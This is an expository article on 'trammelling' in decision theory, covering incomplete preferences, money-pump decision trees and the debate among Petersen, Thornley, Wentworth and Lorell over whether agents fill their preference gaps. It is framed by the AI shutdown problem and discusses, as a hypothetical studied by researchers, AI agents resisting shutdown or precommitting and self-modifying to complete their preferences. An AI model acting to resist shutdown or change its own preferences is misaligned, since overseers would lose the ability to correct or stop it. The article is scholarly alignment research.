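# Trammelling: when past choices make an agent with incomplete preferences act as if they were complete

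## Preference gaps and choices made in sequence

Trammelling is an idea from decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they should. It concerns agents with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. Such an agent still has to choose when it meets one of these pairs, and that choice can settle later ones that its preferences leave open. Trammelling occurs when past choices narrow what the agent may or will choose, so that it acts as if it had ranked the options all along. The name comes from Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a formal study of whether such agents can avoid choosing badly.

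Petersen was responding to a dispute about AI. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to train AI agents to have no preference about how long they run before humans shut them down, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) makes the fullest decision-theoretic case for this. The proposal relies on incomplete preferences, and critics have asked whether an agent that chooses sensibly over time would end up acting as if its preferences were complete. The concepts needed to state that worry come from the general theory of preference and predate the dispute.

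### Gaps and indifference

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference, written X ⪰ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses it to define two other relations. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ⪰ Y holds and Y ⪰ X does not. It is indifferent between them, written X ~ Y, when both hold. When neither holds, the agent has a preference gap, which some authors call a "preferential gap" or "incomparability".

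Preferences are complete if, for any options X and Y, either X ⪰ Y or Y ⪰ X, so complete preferences have no gaps. They are transitive if X ⪰ Z whenever X ⪰ Y and Y ⪰ Z. If preferences over a finite set of options are both complete and transitive, the options form a single ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and each option's utility is a number that represents its place in that ranking.

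A preference gap and indifference can look the same from the outside, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. A small change to one of the options tells them apart. Suppose someone has to choose between a career as an accountant (A) and a career as a musician (B), and prefers neither. Now add one dollar to the accountant's salary and call the result A+. If the person were indifferent between A and B, they would strictly prefer A+ to B. A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so by transitivity A+ is at least as good as B. B can't also be at least as good as A+, because then A would be at least as good as A+ too, and the extra dollar would be worth nothing.

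Most people torn between accounting (A) and music (B) would still have no preference if the accountant's salary rose by a dollar (A+), so they were not indifferent between the two careers. They would also have no preference between B and accounting with a dollar less (A−). They prefer A+ to A and A to A−, but have a preference gap between B and each of the three.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) uses two examples to distinguish indifference from a preference gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills each will prefer one pot once a bill is added to or removed from either. But adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg may still leave someone with no preference between the egg and a long-lost wedding album, which is a preference gap.

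Without this difference, it would not matter whether we called something a gap or an indifference. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, observes that relabelling every indifference as a gap would make an agent with complete preferences no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap must survive some slight worsening of one of the options, and he treats any "gap" that even the slightest worsening would close as an indifference. He also makes a more substantial assumption, that if a rational agent's gap survives a worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other.

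An ordinary preference gap has a width, meaning that it can persist when one option gets somewhat better or worse. Suppose the person cares about meaning and money. Accounting scores 0 for meaning and 10 for money, and music scores 10 and 0. The person has no exact exchange rate between meaning and money. One weighting gives meaning 0.4 and money 0.6, and another reverses them. One career is at least as preferable as another only if it scores at least as high on both weightings. Accounting gets 6 and music 4 on the first weighting, but accounting gets 4 and music 6 on the second, so there is a gap. If a raise lifts accounting's money score to 11, accounting gets 6.6 and 4.4, and the gap remains. It closes only when the money score rises to 15, where accounting beats music on the first weighting and ties with it on the second, or falls to about 6.7, where music ties on the first and wins on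 the second.

Several utility functions can thus describe an agent that a single one cannot. With a single function, having no preference between A and B would mean u(A) = u(B), and having none between A+ and B would mean u(A+) = u(B). Then u(A+) would equal u(A), even though the agent prefers A+ to A. Thornley considers this a defect of the single-number representation, since such preferences are ordinary. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest that the several functions may express an agent's lack of confidence in its own tastes, perhaps because it has not had time to think them through. On that reading, further thought could close a gap. Other gaps might be permanent, and the ones Thornley wants in AI agents are wider than any human example, because no improvement, however large, would make the agent prefer a longer run to a shorter one or the reverse.

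### Why think that gaps exist

Economists have worked with incomplete preferences since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness condition. The best-known case among philosophers is Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career would still not be better than the musical one. Ruth Chang named this pattern of reasoning the Small Improvement Argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, versions of the argument for preferences go back to Leonard Savage in 1954 and R. Duncan Luce in 1958, who credited his to Howard Raiffa.

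Chang concludes from this argument that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to count as exactly equal, but it still makes sense to compare them. Other philosophers resist the argument. Some think that one career is better and we cannot tell which. John Broome and others think that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so it is indeterminate which of the usual relations holds. These objections are about value, and they have less force against gaps in preference, because a person can fail to rank two careers even if there is a fact about which is better.

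How plausible completeness is depends on what "preference" means. If an agent's preferences are just its choices, completeness seems to follow automatically, because the agent always ends up choosing something. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) similarly notes that revealed preference theory in economics, which infers preferences from choices, assumes completeness from the start. But a behavioural definition can leave room for gaps. Thornley says that an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. In his ice cream example, he picks at random between pistachio and mint on Monday, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips on Tuesday. On Wednesday, with the pistachio gone, he reliably chooses mint with chips over plain mint. This preference gap is defined entirely by his choices, although it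 takes three of them to find it.

*Decision Theory* reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preference as a judgment that explains choice. Many of them also deny that rationality requires completeness. In their view, rationality constrains the judgments a person has made but does not oblige anyone to judge every pair of options. Most do require that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without violating any rational requirement, such as transitivity.

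There is also some experimental evidence for preference gaps. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews studies in which people's apparent preferences shift with how an experimenter asks for them. In one, the options were a full clean-up of a polluted beach for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Asked to choose directly, 48% of 104 people took the full clean-up. Another 170 people were instead asked to state the value that would make the two programmes equal for them, and only 12% of their answers favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke conclude that people lack a clear preference between some pairs of options. They may be right, but the answers could also shift because one of the methods distorts a definite preference.

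Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, test for preference gaps more directly. They designed a mechanism that identifies which choices under uncertainty could come from broad classes of complete preferences. A choice outside that set indicates that the person cannot rank the options. They found that when choices did not fit standard expected-utility theory, even flexible models of complete preferences often could not account for them. They also distinguish three reasons why people randomise on purpose (indifference, hedging and incompleteness), so random choice alone is poor evidence of a preference gap.

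### Choosing once

An agent with preference gaps needs a rule for choosing. Optimality permits an option only if the agent finds it at least as good as every alternative. Maximality is more lenient and permits any option unless the agent prefers an alternative. With complete preferences the two rules agree, because having no better alternative is then equivalent to being at least as good as every alternative.

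Optimality and maximality give different results when the agent has a preference gap between A and B. Optimality permits nothing in the set {A, A−, B}, because A is not at least as good as B, B is not at least as good as A, and A− is not at least as good as either. Maximality permits both A and B, because the agent prefers no other option in the set to either of them. It rules out only A−, because the agent prefers A. Petersen describes maximality as the standard condition for agents with incomplete preferences.

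An option is permissible if the agent's preferences and choice rule allow it, and mandatory if they allow nothing else. From {A, A−, B}, both A and B are permissible, so neither is mandatory. From {A, A−}, A is mandatory.

Under maximality, A− is impermissible in {A, A−, B} only because A is available. Without A, the agent faces {A−, B}, where there is a preference gap between the two options, so A− becomes permissible. This is harmless in a single choice but causes trouble over several, because the agent's own earlier choices may remove A.

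### Choosing in sequence

A decision tree sets out choices in order. It has points where the agent chooses, sometimes points where the next step depends on chance, and end points that give the outcomes. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every decision point it might reach. If nothing in the tree depends on chance, each plan leads to one outcome, and plan A dominates plan B if the agent prefers A's outcome to B's.

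Most of the debate is about two small decision trees. In both, the agent starts with A and may swap it for B. If it refuses, it keeps A and the tree ends. If it accepts, it can then swap B for A− in the souring tree, or for A+ in the sweetening tree. The agent knows the whole tree in advance, so a bad result cannot be blamed on ignorance.

| | Refuse the first swap | Accept only the first | Accept both |
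|---|---|---|---|
| Souring tree | A | B | A− |
| Sweetening tree | A | B | A+ |

Now suppose the agent knows what is coming but judges each swap as if it would never make another choice. Gustafsson calls this myopic choice.

In the souring tree, the agent first chooses between A and B. It has a preference gap between them, so it may take either. If it takes B, it then chooses between B and A−. There is a gap here too, so it may swap again and end up with A−. For example, someone might give up an accounting job for music, then give up music for the same accounting job at a dollar less. Neither step goes against the person's preferences, but together they leave the person with a worse job than the one they started with. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each choice would end up with A− a quarter of the time.

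The souring tree exploits preference gaps but not indifference. An agent that was indifferent between A and B, even a short-sighted one, would prefer B to A− and so refuse the second swap.

In the sweetening tree, an agent can miss A+ through one careless choice. If it compares A with B, finds a gap, and keeps A, it never gets the second offer, which would have let it swap B for A+. The coin-tosser stops at A half the time. An indifferent agent that didn't look ahead would do just as badly, since it too might see no reason to accept the first swap. The two agents differ once they look ahead. The indifferent agent can predict that it would take A+ over B at the second swap, so it can treat the first as a choice between A and A+. The agent with a gap can predict only that it might take A+ or might keep B.

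What the agent does when it lacks a preference also matters. Some theorists assume that it sticks with what it has. In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Thornley describes a short-sighted version of this, in which the agent turns down any swap for something that ranks lower on at least one of its utility functions. Such an agent is safe in the souring tree, because it never gives up A. But in the sweetening tree it always ends up with the bad result, because music scores below accounting on one of the two weightings above and the agent therefore refuses the first swap.

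### A loss that preferences permit

Philosophers call set-ups of this sort money pumps, after a more drastic case. Gustafsson tells of a professor in 1955 who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean offers to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and takes a $20 bribe each time. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. Someone who judges each trade alone has to accept all three, because refusing any of them would mean turning down a preferred option.

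Nothing in the souring tree compels the agent like this. It could keep A at the first swap, or B at the second, without going against any preference. Likewise, it could have accepted the first swap in the sweetening tree. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if the agent is rationally required to go along at every step, so the souring tree is non-forcing. It is also an unreliable swindle, because the swindler hopes to end up with the dollar but may only have traded B for A, which need not be in the swindler's interest or against the agent's.

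The agent still has reason to worry, because it prefers A to A−, and a rule that permits it to end up with A− permits a mistake it could have foreseen. Gustafsson goes further and builds a forcing money pump against agents with gaps, but he needs extra premises. The most important one for what follows is that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Under this premise, once A is gone, it makes no difference that the agent used to have it.

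### Three ways of choosing over time

Theorists of choice over time usually consider agents that look ahead in one of three ways. An agent that follows naive choice considers all the plans still available, picks one it finds acceptable, and starts on it without asking whether it will later abandon it. At the next decision point it chooses afresh from the remaining options, so in the souring tree it could set out for B and then, once A is no longer available, accept A−.

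An agent using sophisticated choice works backwards from the end of the decision tree, predicting what it would choose at each later point and treating only the outcomes of those predicted choices as available now. When a later choice is between options separated by a preference gap, the agent needs a further rule to predict which it would take, because its preferences do not determine the choice.

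Resolute choice means choosing a plan at the start and carrying it out, even if the agent could choose differently when considering a later choice on its own. Edward McClennen introduced the idea in 1990, and philosophers still disagree about whether a rational agent may let an earlier plan decide a present choice.

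## What it means for an agent to be trammelled

The simplest kind of trammelling occurs when an earlier plan determines which of two options the agent chooses, though the agent has never ranked them.

### Where the word comes from

Petersen told people who took "trammelling" for an established term that he had made it up, though he thought it fitting. In ordinary English, to trammel someone is to hamper them, and a trammel is a kind of fishing net. One reader guessed that Petersen had the net in mind, because a set of preferences with its gaps filled in has links running everywhere, like a mesh.

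The worry about trammelling predates the term. In *Why Not Subagents?*, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in advance, or modify themselves, in ways that complete those preferences. They were developing an argument that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made in a discussion more than a year earlier.

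Petersen and Wentworth used "trammelling" for different things, and Thornley has since used it in a third way. In a comment on Petersen's post, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that its arguments moved the term away from its usual meaning. But the term hardly had a usual meaning, and Wentworth admitted that he had barely encountered it. It helps to start with one definition precise enough to apply to a decision tree and compare the other senses with it.

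### A definition

A choice rule takes the options an agent faces and returns the permissible ones. Write C(S) for the options that are permissible from a set S when the agent has no history, and C(S after h) for those that are permissible from the same set after history h. A history consists of the options the agent has faced so far and what it chose each time. Let x and y be two options with a preference gap between them. History h trammels the agent on the pair {x, y} if

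C({x, y}) = {x, y}, but C({x, y} after h) contains only one of them.

In other words, the agent could have taken either option, and its past has made one of them mandatory.

Under maximality, the first condition always holds for a pair with a gap, so the condition matters only for agents that follow other rules. For example, an agent might always take the cheaper of two options it can't rank. It chooses reliably between them, but it would do so whatever its history, so its history has not trammelled it.

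The definition is about which choices the agent's preferences permit. Petersen follows the philosopher Richard Bradley in distinguishing these from the choices that the preferences make mandatory and the choices the agent actually makes. Someone who can't rank accounting (A) and music (B) might pick music today. If their preferences still permit accounting tomorrow, today's choice hasn't trammelled them on {A, B}. They could pick music every time without being trammelled in this sense, so long as accounting stayed permissible. Wentworth doubts that the difference between "mandatory" and "actually chosen" matters for an agent that people need to be able to shut down.

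Complete preferences leave no gaps, so by definition no history can trammel an agent that has them. Past choices also give such an agent no reason to favour one of two options it is indifferent between. Suppose it is indifferent between A and B, and it once gave up an option Z that it prefers to A. By transitivity it also prefers Z to B, so having given up Z is no reason to favour either A or B now. If there is a gap between A and B instead, the agent can prefer Z to A without preferring Z to B. Having given up Z can then count against A but not against B.

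Gustafsson's premise is that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. If C picks out the rational choices, this means that C(S after h) = C(S) for every history h, so the premise also implies that a rational agent can't be trammelled.

### The souring tree, step by step

The second swap in the souring tree is a choice from {B, A−}. If the agent has made no earlier choices, maximality permits either option, so C({B, A−}) = {B, A−}.

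Suppose the agent had A and swapped it for B. What it may do next depends on its choice rule. For a short-sighted agent, both options are still permissible, so its history hasn't trammelled it.

At the start, a resolute agent rules out the plan that leads to A−, because it prefers A. If it sets out for B, it will keep B at the second swap. So C({B, A−} after h) = {B}, and the agent's history has trammelled it on {B, A−}.

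Thornley and Petersen each proposed a rule that gives the same result here. Under Thornley's Caprice Rule, the agent excludes every sequence of trades that is worse than another available one and picks arbitrarily among the rest. Swapping A for B and then B for A− is worse than making no swaps, so the agent excludes it. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), permits any plan that is undominated now and was not beaten earlier by another plan that is also undominated now. At the second swap, keeping B and taking A− are both undominated, but at the start B was permissible and A− was not, so DSM permits only B.

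By the definition above, an agent that may take B at the first swap and never ends up with A− must be trammelled at the second. It can avoid this only by refusing the first swap, as Wentworth and Lorell's agent does when it turns down every trade across a gap.

### The five completions

A completion is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps every preference the agent has and fills every gap with a preference or an indifference. In the souring tree, the agent's only preference is for A over A−, so a completion only has to place B. B can go in five places: above A, level with A, between A and A−, level with A−, or below A−. Petersen lists the same five rankings in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, for two outcomes in which nobody presses an AI's shutdown button and one in which somebody does.

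Three options have thirteen possible rankings if ties are allowed. Five put A above A−, five put A− above A, and three tie them. Adding options to the A side adds completions. With A+ in the set as well, B has seven possible places.

An agent that had one of these completions and knew the whole tree would aim for the outcome it ranked highest. This determines which paths fit each completion.

| Completion | Could end with A | Could end with B | Could end with A− |
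|---|---|---|---|
| B ≻ A ≻ A− | no | yes | no |
| A ~ B ≻ A− | yes | yes | no |
| A ≻ B ≻ A− | yes | no | no |
| A ≻ A− ~ B | yes | no | no |
| A ≻ A− ≻ B | yes | no | no |

Suppose an agent with the gap swaps A for B and then keeps B. Only two completions fit this behavior, the one that ranks B above A and the one that ties them. The swap eliminates the other three, since an agent with any of those would have kept A. Keeping B eliminates nothing further, because an agent with either remaining completion would also keep B.

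Petersen lists five completions, including some with ties, and two of them are consistent with a path of this kind. He describes such a path as consistent with only one, which is true if ties don't count. The difference doesn't affect the second swap, since both completions rank B over A−.

If the agent refuses the first swap and keeps A, four completions are consistent with its choice. Two of them rank B above A−, one ranks them equally, and one ranks A− above B, so this path leaves the ranking of that pair unsettled. If the agent takes both swaps and ends with A−, no completion fits its behavior, because every completion keeps the preference for A over A−. In this tree, the agent avoids the loss exactly when some complete ranking would explain its behavior.

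### Same options, different past

Both completions that survive the path to B rank B over A−, yet an agent offered just B and A−, with no history, could take either. The agent's choices are therefore path-dependent, meaning that what it may choose depends on how it got there as well as on its preferences and options.

Two people have the same preferences about careers. One gave up an accounting job for music and is now offered it back for a dollar less. The other has never had an accounting job and is choosing between music and that same lower-paid job. Neither can rank music against the lower-paid job. If both stick to plans they would have accepted at the start, the first has to stay in music and the second may choose either. An observer who knew all their preferences but saw only the present choice could not tell which of them was free to take the accounting job.

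Not every history has this effect. Suppose the first person gave up teaching for music instead, and has gaps between teaching and both other careers. They have given up nothing that they prefer to accounting at the lower salary. When the accounting offer comes, they may accept it, just as they could have with no history.

For a planning agent, a history trammels on {x, y} when the agent passed up an option that it prefers to x but not to y, and then has to choose y. Petersen similarly writes that an agent may reliably pick one of two options it can't compare because, when it chose its plan, another option was available that it preferred to one of the two. However, he doesn't call this trammelling if the agent knew the decision tree when it chose.

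In the sweetening tree, by contrast, the second swap brings A+. An agent that considers whole plans rules out A at the start because it prefers A+, so it always accepts the first swap. Petersen points out that DSM then lets it end up with either A+ or B. It could also have chosen either of those with no history, so its past hasn't trammelled it on {B, A+}.

Even so, the agent always gives up A for B, despite having a preferential gap between them. Someone who saw only the first swap might think that the agent preferred B. A future option makes the swap mandatory, but the definition covers only the effect of past options. Some people who worry about trammelling have this forward-looking case in mind.

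### One pair, some pairs, all pairs

Trammelling comes in degrees. With the options A+, A, A− and B, the agent has three gaps, one between B and each of the others. In the souring tree, giving up A for B trammels a planning agent only on {B, A−}. The agent isn't trammelled on {A, B}, because it has given up nothing better than A and so could take A back if someone offered it again.

If it gives up A+ for B instead, its history trammels it on two pairs. It can no longer accept A or A− in place of B, because it could have had A+. It can still go back to A+. Adding a better option, A++, doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that gives up A++ for B must refuse A+, A and A− from then on but may still return to A++.

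*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains a general result along these lines for agents that discover new options as they go. Petersen sorts the options into groups so that the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same group. He proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent's choice stays open among at least as many options as there are groups. The example has two groups, one with the versions of A and the other with B, and the best option in each always stays open. Under those assumptions, an agent that follows his rule can be trammelled on some pairs but never on all of them.

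Trammelling could go further in an agent that learned a new preference from every arbitrary choice. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suggested that the Caprice Rule works like this: whenever the agent chooses between options without a preference, it adds one, along with any others that follow from it. Swapping A for B would then create a preference for B over A and, by transitivity, for B over A−. This would fill two gaps, including the one that the plan-based rules leave open. Thornley agreed that the agent's preferences would move towards completeness, but replied that they would become complete only after it had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen.

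### Four senses in use

Petersen introduced the word "trammelling" for an objection to his own proposal. The objection, which he called the Trammelling Concern, is that an agent following DSM will eventually behave like an agent that has complete preferences and chooses optimally. This might happen in particular decision trees, or only after many varied choices. Full convergence of this kind is trammelling on all pairs.

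In a reply to Wentworth, Petersen gave a different account of trammelling, as the shrinking of the set of permissible options as a result of repeated choice. His baseline differs from that of the definition above. That definition compares what the agent may take from {B, A−} after its first swap with what it could have taken from {B, A−} with no history. Petersen compares it with what was permissible at the start of the tree, when A was also available. A− was not permissible then either, so on his account the agent has lost nothing by swapping A for B.

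The comparison has a different result if the agent didn't expect the second swap. Suppose it thinks its choice between A and B is final, picks B, and then discovers that it could swap B for A−. It didn't rule out A− at the start because it hadn't considered that option. Petersen extends DSM to such cases by having the agent assess its options as if the new branch had always been in the tree. The agent then reliably keeps B, and Petersen agrees that it is trammelled.

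Thornley calls an agent trammelled when it treats a gap as a strict preference to avoid a loss. He counts a resolute agent in the souring tree as trammelled if it reliably keeps B over A−, whether or not it foresaw the choice. He adds that trammelling can only turn gaps into preferences, not reverse existing ones. The five completions illustrate this, since they place B differently but all keep A above A−.

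Wentworth has in mind an agent that commits to trades between options it can't rank because the trades together give it a result it prefers. Suppose it expects to end up with A half the time and B half the time. It could commit to swapping A for B in 20% of cases and B for A+ in another 20%. It would then get A 30% of the time, A+ 20% and B 50%. The chance of B is the same as before, and some of the chance of A has become a chance of A+, which the agent prefers to A. To get this improvement, it has to trade in both directions. It can commit to these trades before it has chosen anything, so trammelling in this sense needs no past choices.

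| Sense | Is an agent that swaps A for B in the souring tree, and then keeps B, trammelled? |
|---|---|
| Convergence to a complete agent (Petersen) | Not by this tree alone. It acts like a complete agent here, but two completions still fit and other gaps may stay open. |
| Shrinking of the permissible set (Petersen) | No, if it foresaw the second swap, because A− was never permissible. Yes, if it didn't. |
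| A gap acted on as a strict preference (Thornley) | Yes. It reliably keeps B over A−. |
| Precommitted trades across a gap (Wentworth) | No. Trading from A to B to A− would be a loss, so it has no reason to commit to both trades. |

All four senses permit the same behaviour in this tree. They differ on what that behaviour should be compared with, and on whether the problem is a narrowed choice, a predictable choice or a profitable trade.

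### Acting as if complete and becoming complete

An agent can be trammelled without any change in its preferences. In as-if completion, its choices along a path match some completion, whatever its actual preferences are. In a real preference change, a preference or an indifference replaces the gap and governs choices off the path as well. The musician who turns down accounting at a dollar less could be an example of either. They may still be unable to rank the two jobs, and refuse the offer only because they once had a better version of it, so they could have accepted if they had never had that better job. Or giving up accounting may have changed them, so that they now prefer music to the lower-paid job and would refuse it whatever they had been offered before. Either way, music is the only permissible choice after that history, so the definition counts both as trammelling. Thornley has also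 raised the possibility of a partial preference, where an agent reliably picks B over A− but would spend nothing to make B more likely.

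## The view that agents with preference gaps will fill them

Nate Soares, John Wentworth and David Lorell expect agents with preference gaps to really change their preferences. In their view, an agent that thinks ahead can get more of what it already wants by committing itself to fill its gaps, and a capable agent will do so. Their argument began as a correction to a model that Wentworth once defended.

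### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes systems that nobody can exploit but that have no utility function. One example is an eater who prefers pepperoni pizza when they have pepperoni and mushroom when they have mushroom, and so never swaps one for the other. Wentworth models this eater as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can each veto a trade. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. Neither objects to swapping plain cheese for one of the toppings, or one topping for both, but one of them vetoes any swap between pepperoni and mushroom.

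Wentworth argued that a large enough committee can represent any preferences that don't run in a circle. The person torn between accounting and music is in effect a committee of two, with one member for each weighting of meaning and money. On this model, a preference gap is a steady disposition to keep what one has. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (Wentworth, 2023), he uses "no preference" to mean that the agent won't give up either option to get the other. Thornley instead says that an agent lacks a preference when it sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other.

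Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Whether the market as a whole accepts a deal depends on which traders hold the wealth, and that depends on earlier trades. No trader agrees to a deal that leaves them worse off, so an outsider can't drain the market through a series of deals. Wentworth concluded that a system could be safe from exploitation without maximising any utility function.

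Soares agreed, but pointed out that a committee can also do badly by passing up certain gains. Suppose a market consists of Alice and Bob, and they receive two offers. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, they would have had two more peppers between them and the same number of mushrooms, and Alice could have given Bob one of the peppers.

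Alice and Bob could sometimes gain even without sharing afterwards. Suppose a coin toss decides which of them will receive a million dollars at a cost of one dollar to the other. Before the toss, both benefit from agreeing to accept the deal whichever way the coin lands, even though the loser would later want to veto it. Soares accepts that many existing systems miss gains like these, but he expects highly capable AI systems to take them.

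This persuaded Wentworth. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell explain that his earlier model let the members trade goods but not make contracts about future trades.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a pizza that John and David have to choose together. The numbers give each person's utility for each topping.

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
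| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

They get a few chances to exchange their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. In the notation used so far, mushroom is A, pepperoni is A+ and anchovy is B.

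John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would like the combined result, a move from mushroom to pepperoni. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. From then on they act on a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The contract can help even if they never receive both offers on the same evening. Suppose that on half of all evenings they start with mushroom and can swap it only for anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. Without the contract they refuse every offer, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. With it they accept every offer, so they still eat anchovy half the time but eat pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half.

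On the mushroom evenings, though, the contract leaves John with a pizza he likes less than the one he gave up. He would refuse the swap if he could decide after seeing the offer, so he has to bind himself beforehand.

The contract could also leave one of them worse off. Each swap from mushroom to anchovy raises David's utility by two units and lowers John's by one. Each swap from anchovy to pepperoni raises John's by two and lowers David's by one. If the second kind of swap happens more than twice as often as the first, David ends up with less utility than he would have had without the contract.

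Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When John and David sign, separate random draws decide whether each gives up his veto. They choose the probabilities so that the expected share of anchovy stays the same. Raising John's chance of giving up his veto increases that share, and raising David's decreases it.

To find the right probabilities, they can start with both at 1. If that would give them a larger share of anchovy than before, they reduce John's probability until the share returns to its original level. If it would give them a smaller share, they reduce David's instead. They then get more pepperoni and less mushroom, with the same share of anchovy. Both prefer this, whatever their exact utilities, because both rank pepperoni above mushroom.

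### A numerical case

A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gave a numerical example of this kind of trade. In the example, an agent that refuses every swap across its gaps will end up with A+ 10% of the time, A 40% and B 50%. If it committed to some swaps in both directions, it could get A+ 40% of the time, A 10% and B 50%.

| | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the commitment | 10 | 40 | 50 |
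| Swaps from A to B | 0 | −30 | +30 |
| Swaps from B to A+ | +30 | 0 | −30 |
| With the commitment | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Suppose the agent gets one offer of B whenever it starts with A, and one offer of A+ whenever it starts with B. To move 30 of the 40 points from A to B, it has to accept the offer of B at a rate of 30/40, or 0.75. To move 30 of the 50 points from B to A+, it has to accept the offer of A+ at a rate of 30/50, or 0.6. The second rate applies only when the agent started with B, not when it has just swapped A for B.

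Other rates would work too. If the agent accepts a share *x* of the swaps from A to B and a share *y* of the swaps from B to A+, its chance of ending with B stays the same as long as 40*x* = 50*y*, or *y* = 0.8*x*. The higher *x* is, the more the agent gains. At the maximum, it accepts every swap from A to B and 80% of the swaps from B to A+, so it ends with A+ half the time and B half the time. Wentworth and Lorell's method leads to the same rates. If both rates were 1, B's share would fall to 40%, so the second rate must fall until B's share is back at 50%.

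### Why gaps would be unstable

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Here, the agent prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. This pattern also separates a preference gap from indifference, so an agent with a gap of this kind has strongly incomplete preferences.

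They argue that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always find a commitment that improves its prospects by its own standards, as in the pizza case. They also argue that if an agent's preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them.

The proof of the second claim starts by sorting the options into groups, merging groups until there is no preference within any group and at least one preference between any two groups. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, which is in a different group, and Z is in Y's group. The agent must have a preference between X and Z. Otherwise it would prefer X to Y and have no preference between Z and either, which is strong incompleteness. It can't prefer Z to X, because it would then prefer Z to Y by transitivity, and there are no preferences within a group. So it prefers X to Z. Repeating this step shows that it prefers everything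 in X's group to everything in Y's. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and each option's utility can be the position of its group.

Together, the two claims imply that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that has them can keep gaining by changing them until they fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and hope that someone else will make it rigorous.

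One commenter objected that a randomised contract might not fill all the agent's preference gaps, since the random draws could leave a veto in place. Wentworth replied that he hadn't claimed to describe the best contract, and that if any contract would improve the agent's prospects, its original preferences were leaving it worse off than it could be.

The rates from the numerical case illustrate this if they are the probabilities of two independent draws made once, at the start. At 0.75 and 0.6, there is a 10% chance that the agent makes neither commitment and keeps both gaps, so it could improve the contract further. At 1 and 0.8, it always commits to swapping A for B. A fifth of the time it still has no preference between B and A+, but it ranks both above A. A utility function that gives B and A+ the same value then represents its preferences.

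### A change made in advance

The contract changes what John and David will do in cases unrelated to the gain. Once both have given up their vetoes, they will make two swaps they used to refuse: mushroom for anchovy, even when nobody offers them pepperoni, and anchovy for pepperoni, even if they never had mushroom. The change goes further than as-if completion because the new ranking applies regardless of their past.

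The agent could make a smaller change than adopting a new ranking. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that an agent might do better to commit to a policy than to a fixed set of preferences, because the value of holding an option can change over time. For example, a mushroom pizza that John and David could trade for sausage is worth less to them as the time for trading runs out. Their policy could be to accept a swap early in the evening and refuse it later.

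Thornley has admitted that an agent may have little reason to resist changes like these. An agent that prefers X to Y would normally object to having that preference reversed, because it would then choose Y. But if an agent with a gap between X and Y comes to prefer X, it will choose X, which its old preferences already allowed. In 2023, Thornley called this "a serious limitation" of his proposal. He hoped that training could make agents want to keep their existing pattern of preferences.

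### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted designers

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument depends on a short-sighted veto rule. When they have mushroom, John and David refuse anchovy even if pepperoni is certain to come next. An agent that looks ahead and follows Thornley's Caprice Rule would accept anchovy to get pepperoni, and wouldn't need a contract.

Thornley concludes that the agent is under no pressure to fill its preference gaps. If it can foresee which swaps will be available, it can avoid bad sequences while keeping its gaps. If it can't, it may end up with A when it could have had A+, but it won't know this and so has no reason to change its preferences. He compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

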